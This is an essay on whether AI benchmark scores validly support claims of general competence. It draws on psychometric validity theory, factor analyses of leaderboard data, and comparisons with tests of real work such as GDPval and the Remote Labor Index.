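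High scores on a coding benchmark may reflect engineering competence or something else, such as familiarity with well-known open-source projects. Both explanations predict that newer models will score higher, so another year of rising scores wouldn't support one over the other. But only the competence explanation predicts that high scorers will do about as well on a company's private code.

Another check is whether coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as her test score. If it does, the test can still be a valid measure of intellectual functioning. If only the score improves, the test is a poor measure. Developers coach their models heavily, so it matters whether the training that raises a benchmark score also improves the models' work elsewhere.

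Validity also comes in degrees. In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, although creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. The square of a correlation is the proportion of variance that two measures share, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, about 36% of the variance is probably relevant. Creativity therefore accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variance, and more studies would narrow the range.

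Their example of an intelligence test shows how easily researchers can misname a general factor. An investigator tries seven subtests and finds that four of them, including vocabulary and arithmetic, correlate strongly. The other three, including reaction time, don't fit the pattern. He decides that intelligence is skill with words. Low scorers also express their ideas badly and misread complex directions, which seems to support his view. But performance on a block puzzle, which the examiner explains only with gestures, also depends strongly on the same factor, so he has to reconsider his interpretation.

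The general factor in benchmark scores has the same problem. It might reflect general competence, or only skill at short, clearly specified tasks, since most of the benchmarks behind it use such tasks. Scores on more benchmarks of the same form would correlate with it either way. Like the puzzle without words, a long, vaguely specified task would be more informative.

### Agreement between different methods

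A test can also fail by agreeing too well with tests of different traits. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) ask for both convergent evidence, which is agreement between different ways of measuring the same trait, and discriminant evidence, which is weaker agreement between measures of different traits. Researchers need both because test scores depend on the method as well as the trait, so two tests can correlate because they share either one.

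In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The low correlation with the test suggests that the classmates were mostly reporting what they thought of each child overall, so the high correlation between the ratings may not show that courteous children are honest.

Campbell and Fiske's classic example of failure is a test of social intelligence, with subtests on skills such as remembering names and faces or recognising other people's moods. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at 0.28 on average, but with subtests of general mental alertness at 0.33, even leaving out pairs with a similar format. These results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

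Agreement between two tests is stronger evidence of validity when their methods differ more. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum, which runs from agreement between nearly identical tests, showing that a result is repeatable, to agreement between tests that share as little as possible except the trait being measured. Two multiple-choice exams that rank AI models in the same order are close to the reliability end. Agreement between a multiple-choice exam and the judgment of clients who have paid for the models' work would be close to the validity end.

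However, researchers can't always tell traits from methods. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* lists this ambiguity as one reason modern statistical versions of the framework have not spread further. In AI, the ability to keep track of a long document could be either. It is an unwanted influence on scores in a test of legal knowledge, but part of the ability being measured in a test of whether an agent can run a legal case.

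### From "80%" to "a competent engineer"

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the testing literature explained how to collect many kinds of evidence but gave little help in choosing between them. Testers could pick whatever evidence was easiest to collect and treat it as sufficient. Kane compared this to an old joke in which a pilot who has lost his radio and compass in a storm tells the passengers that they are completely lost but making excellent time because of a strong tail wind.

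His remedy is to write out each inference between the score and the conclusion, and then look for evidence where the argument is weakest. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, names four inferences. Here they are for the claim that a system is a competent engineer because it scored 80% on a coding benchmark:

| Inference | Claim | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
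| Scoring | The system solved 80% of the benchmark's tasks | The benchmark accepts correct solutions and rejects faulty ones |
| Generalisation | It would solve about 80% of similar tasks | The tasks are a large and fair sample of their kind |
| Extrapolation | It would do an engineer's work well | The work needs the same abilities in similar proportions |
| Implications | A company can employ it as an engineer | The benefits outweigh the cost of its failures |

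If the unsolved tasks are broken, the argument fails at the scoring step, and the score understates the system's ability. If they are sound, the effect on the later steps of the argument depends on how the failures are distributed.

Two hypothetical systems both score 80% on a benchmark. The erratic one has an 80% chance of solving any task. The limited one always solves tasks that need changes to one file, and always fails the other 20%, which need coordinated changes to several. Both would score about 80% again on new tasks with the same mix, so the total score generalises equally well for both. But the claim that a system can do "tasks like these" is false of the limited system for all the tasks that need coordinated changes.

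Wording can also weaken the generalisation step. Jo and Wilson point out that benchmark designers usually write each question in just one way, while users might ask it in many. Adding more questions doesn't show whether the system copes with other wordings.

The unsolved part of a benchmark matters most when the score is used to predict performance on other work. In a job where half of the tasks involve several files, the limited system would complete 50% of them and the erratic one still 80%. Now suppose an assignment consists of ten tasks from the original mix and fails unless all ten succeed. With one attempt at each task, either system would finish about 11% of assignments. With a reliable automatic check and three attempts at each task, the erratic system would finish 92%, while the limited one would stay at 11%. Both systems had the same benchmark score, so the score could not reveal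 these differences. The job will also include work that has no counterpart in the benchmark, such as finding out what a client really wants.

A manager may still have reason to choose the limited system. If she knows that it fails on tasks involving several files, she can give those tasks to a person and trust the system with the rest. Any of the erratic system's solutions might be wrong, so without an automatic check she would have to review them all. An unsolved part of a benchmark can therefore refute the claim of general competence without making the system useless, provided that somebody has identified what the unsolved tasks have in common.

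*Validation of educational assessments* describes the kinds of evidence that support each step. Careful item wording and trained raters support the scoring step, and a sampling plan with enough items supports generalisation. Extrapolation needs a realistic setting, among other things. A benchmark's designers can collect the evidence for scoring and generalisation without watching a system do the job.

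### How benchmarks fare

The best-known criticism of "general" benchmarks is *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021). Raji and colleagues argued that being large and varied isn't enough to make a benchmark a measure of general ability, because someone still chose what to include. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, a general benchmark can't have content validity, because no one has defined the set of tasks it is supposed to sample.

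A benchmark could still have construct validity despite that criticism, but its designers would have to present other evidence. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) checked 445 language model benchmarks for such evidence. According to Zhu (2026), who gives their main figures in *One Capability or Many?*, only 53.4% of the benchmarks (about 238) presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. More than half also used a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition, according to Branford and Kraft (2026) in *The Benchmark Trap*. These counts cover only what designers reported, so some benchmarks that presented no evidence of validity may still be valid.

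Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test their measures as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. AI researchers can borrow psychologists' methods, but they shouldn't assume that a test is sound because psychologists use it.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's approach to AI by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure and kept 48 for the main analysis, leaving out eight that either no longer separated the models or had answer-format problems. If the concepts are distinct, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

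Among capability benchmarks, rankings agreed about as well between benchmarks for different concepts as between benchmarks for the same concept, except for summarisation. The researchers then fitted the one-parameter formula to individual answers, giving each model either one ability for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate ability for each. Separate abilities improved predictions, measured by AUC, by an average of 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. So a second ability helped slightly less when the two benchmarks were meant to measure different things.

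The method can detect a real difference. Some safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, while others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, and modeling the two as separate abilities improved predictions by 0.062. Designers created the second kind to catch a fault that the first kind missed, and it seems to have done so.

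A few benchmarks appear to measure something other than what they are meant to measure. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as whether Maria or John is strong, when the text says only that both often go to the gym. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Developers often report it as their only bias result, so a model that had become better at reasoning could seem to have become fairer.

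Desai and colleagues also found that the method of testing strongly affected results. When they compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked the models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like refusal benchmarks with free-form answers.

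The weak separation between reasoning and knowledge is only limited evidence that models have a general ability. The study used only tasks with a single question and a single answer, so its capability benchmarks share much of their method. The researchers also did not correct for a general factor, which could raise the correlations between concepts as much as those within them. Their findings held for models from both before and after October 2024, so the pattern is not confined to one generation of models. Researchers need benchmarks of longer tasks to learn whether the agreement between capability benchmarks extends to work.

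### Do economic benchmarks measure something else?

Zhu's own study includes such benchmarks. It uses the 6 July 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. After Zhu removed entries with too few scores, 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks remained. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as a particular level of reasoning effort, so the same model can appear several times.

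Zhu calls four of the twelve benchmarks economic because they imitate paid work. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 has agents work at a computer's command line, and the other two test agents that use tools to complete tasks such as banking procedures. The remaining eight benchmarks test knowledge, scientific coding, the use of long texts and instruction following. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

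Zhu wrote down predictions and thresholds in advance:

| Prediction | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of the variance that benchmarks share | 74.5% |
| That factor follows release date | Date accounts for at least 30% of it | 50.5% |
| Adjusting for date weakens the factor | Its share falls by at least 15 points | It fell by 14.9 points, to 59.6% |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | The standard rule retains such a factor after the adjustment | It doesn't |
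| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | A clear gain overall, and gains on most of the four | Yes, with linear methods |

The plan is a strength, though not quite as strong as a public registration. Zhu's computer records show that the plan existed 59 minutes before the data, but Zhu deposited it publicly only afterwards. Zhu also reported a result that missed its threshold by a tenth of a point as a miss, which suggests that the thresholds were not changed.

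Zhu adjusted for date by subtracting each benchmark's linear trend over time, much as Kearns had corrected for model size. The fall of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept one configuration per model, which left 89 models, the share fell by 24.1 points. Release date clearly accounts for part of the general factor, but we can't tell from these data how much. Like Krakauer's adjustment, Zhu's also removes real progress.

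Zhu counted the factors by parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues with those from random data. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept only one factor. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks did load mainly on the same one. But so did Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and a general-knowledge test that penalises made-up answers. The knowledge test's loading was 0.69, higher than those of the two tool-use benchmarks (0.54 and 0.50). If this factor is real, it may reflect the ability to work through long tasks and avoid confident mistakes more than it reflects economic value.

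Zhu tested the last prediction, about forecasting, by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, using either their plain average or three factors. Release date and model size alone explained 46% of the variation in economic scores, the plain average explained 77%, and the three factors explained 81%. The small improvement from using the factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by about a sixth, or 0.037 in standardised units (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks but uncertain for τ²-Bench, one of the tool-use tests.

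Those results come from ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting noise. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, the three factors instead did worse than the plain average on all four benchmarks. These methods were less accurate to begin with, and 96 configurations is a small sample for them, so the linear results probably deserve more weight, although the plan didn't specify which method would count.

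The gain doesn't show a special economic ability, either. Three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, where the average gain was slightly larger (0.048). A plain average gives every benchmark equal weight, whereas the factors let the forecast rely more on benchmarks that resemble the hidden one. When Zhu hid GDPval, the forecast could still use both versions of Terminal-Bench. Zhu acknowledges not having run the harder test of hiding all four economic benchmarks at once.

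Zhu concludes that researchers should look at both factor structure and prediction, since the two can disagree. For a claim of general competence, the more important result may be how well a plain average of other benchmarks predicts GDPval scores. Exceptions include Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which did markedly worse than its other scores predicted, and Grok 4.3 without reasoning, which did better than predicted by more than a standard deviation. But every number in the analysis comes from the leaderboard, so even a perfect forecast of GDPval scores would not test Kane's extrapolation step.

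### Evidence from work itself

GDPval resembles real work more closely than most benchmarks do. OpenAI released it in September 2025, and experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote its tasks based on their own jobs. A task might be to write a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and it comes with the necessary files and a description of the expected result. Other professionals then compare the system's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, they judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons.

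The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a month later, uses 240 whole freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture and game development. Each project comes with the client's brief and the work that a paid freelancer delivered. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent at launch passed on 2.5% of the projects.

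Both results are for models that are now far behind the frontier, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The gap between the results is still informative, because both tests were run on models of the same generation and used human work as the standard.

Part of the gap probably comes from the unit of work. GDPval scores a single, well-specified deliverable. A freelance project can contain several, and a client may reject all of it over one unusable file. If a project needed five independent deliverables and an agent had a 48% chance on each, it would complete about 2.5% of projects. The match with the real figure is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that an agent can succeed on about half of the deliverables and still complete almost none of the projects.

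The kinds of work also differ. GDPval's tasks mostly call for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle relatively well. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to produce video or three-dimensional models and notice when they look wrong. Checking visual work is a sub-skill that writing a legal brief doesn't require. Neither set represents all work, since both leave out physical jobs and most of the contact with colleagues and clients through which people learn what to do.

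A change of scoring can also turn a test of work into a ranking of models against each other. Zhu's source gives each model on GDPval an Elo rating, a method from chess, based on comparisons between the models' outputs. It doesn't report how often GDPval's judges preferred a model to a human expert. A model rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their comparisons, but a client might reject the work of both. The rating has no upper limit and can keep rising without anyone checking whether the work is acceptable.

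Research is harder to judge because nobody has the right answer in advance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026, describes two case studies in which agents were given research questions from unpublished work and the original authors assessed the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Much of the agents' work would have earned credit on a coding benchmark, where a program succeeds if it runs and passes its tests, but the authors were judging whether the research answered the question.

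Two cases can't establish a failure rate. Even if the authors would accept three-quarters of such results in the long run, they would reject both results in a pair about one time in 16. METR's finding that none of the models' designs for new evaluations were useful agrees with the two rejections. Because it came from different judges and a different task, it is convergent evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense, though still from AI research alone.

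### Choosing between a benchmark and a judge

When a benchmark and a test of real work disagree, the test of work may be the one that is wrong. Cronbach and Meehl warn that a criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test it is used to check. The first modern intelligence test gained acceptance because its scores agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils. Once other evidence supported the test, a high score outweighed the complaints of three teachers who thought a child was stupid.

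Human judges of AI work can be wrong in similar ways. Professionals who compare two reports may prefer the more polished one and miss an error in its figures. Researchers who assess an agent's answer to their own question may mark it down for taking a different approach. Finding out whether they were right requires further evidence, such as whether other researchers reach the same verdict without knowing who did the work, or whether the rejected finding holds up when someone repeats the study.

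The developer who makes the claim also has to accept results that count against it. Cronbach and Meehl argue that nobody can keep claiming that a test measures a quality after repeated negative results. The developer therefore has to name the kinds of work, the judges and the required success rate before the agent starts. Otherwise, the developer could dismiss each rejected project as an unfair task, and no result could show that the claim is false.

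Such a trial takes more work when the claim is of general competence, because a random sample can miss rare kinds of project. If clients accept 29 randomly chosen projects in a row, evaluators can be 95% confident that the true acceptance rate is above 90%, since a system with a 90% rate would achieve such a run only about 5% of the time. But if one project in a hundred needs a sub-skill that the system lacks completely, a random sample of 29 would contain no such project about three-quarters of the time. To detect such gaps, evaluators would have to list the kinds of work in advance and test the rare ones separately.
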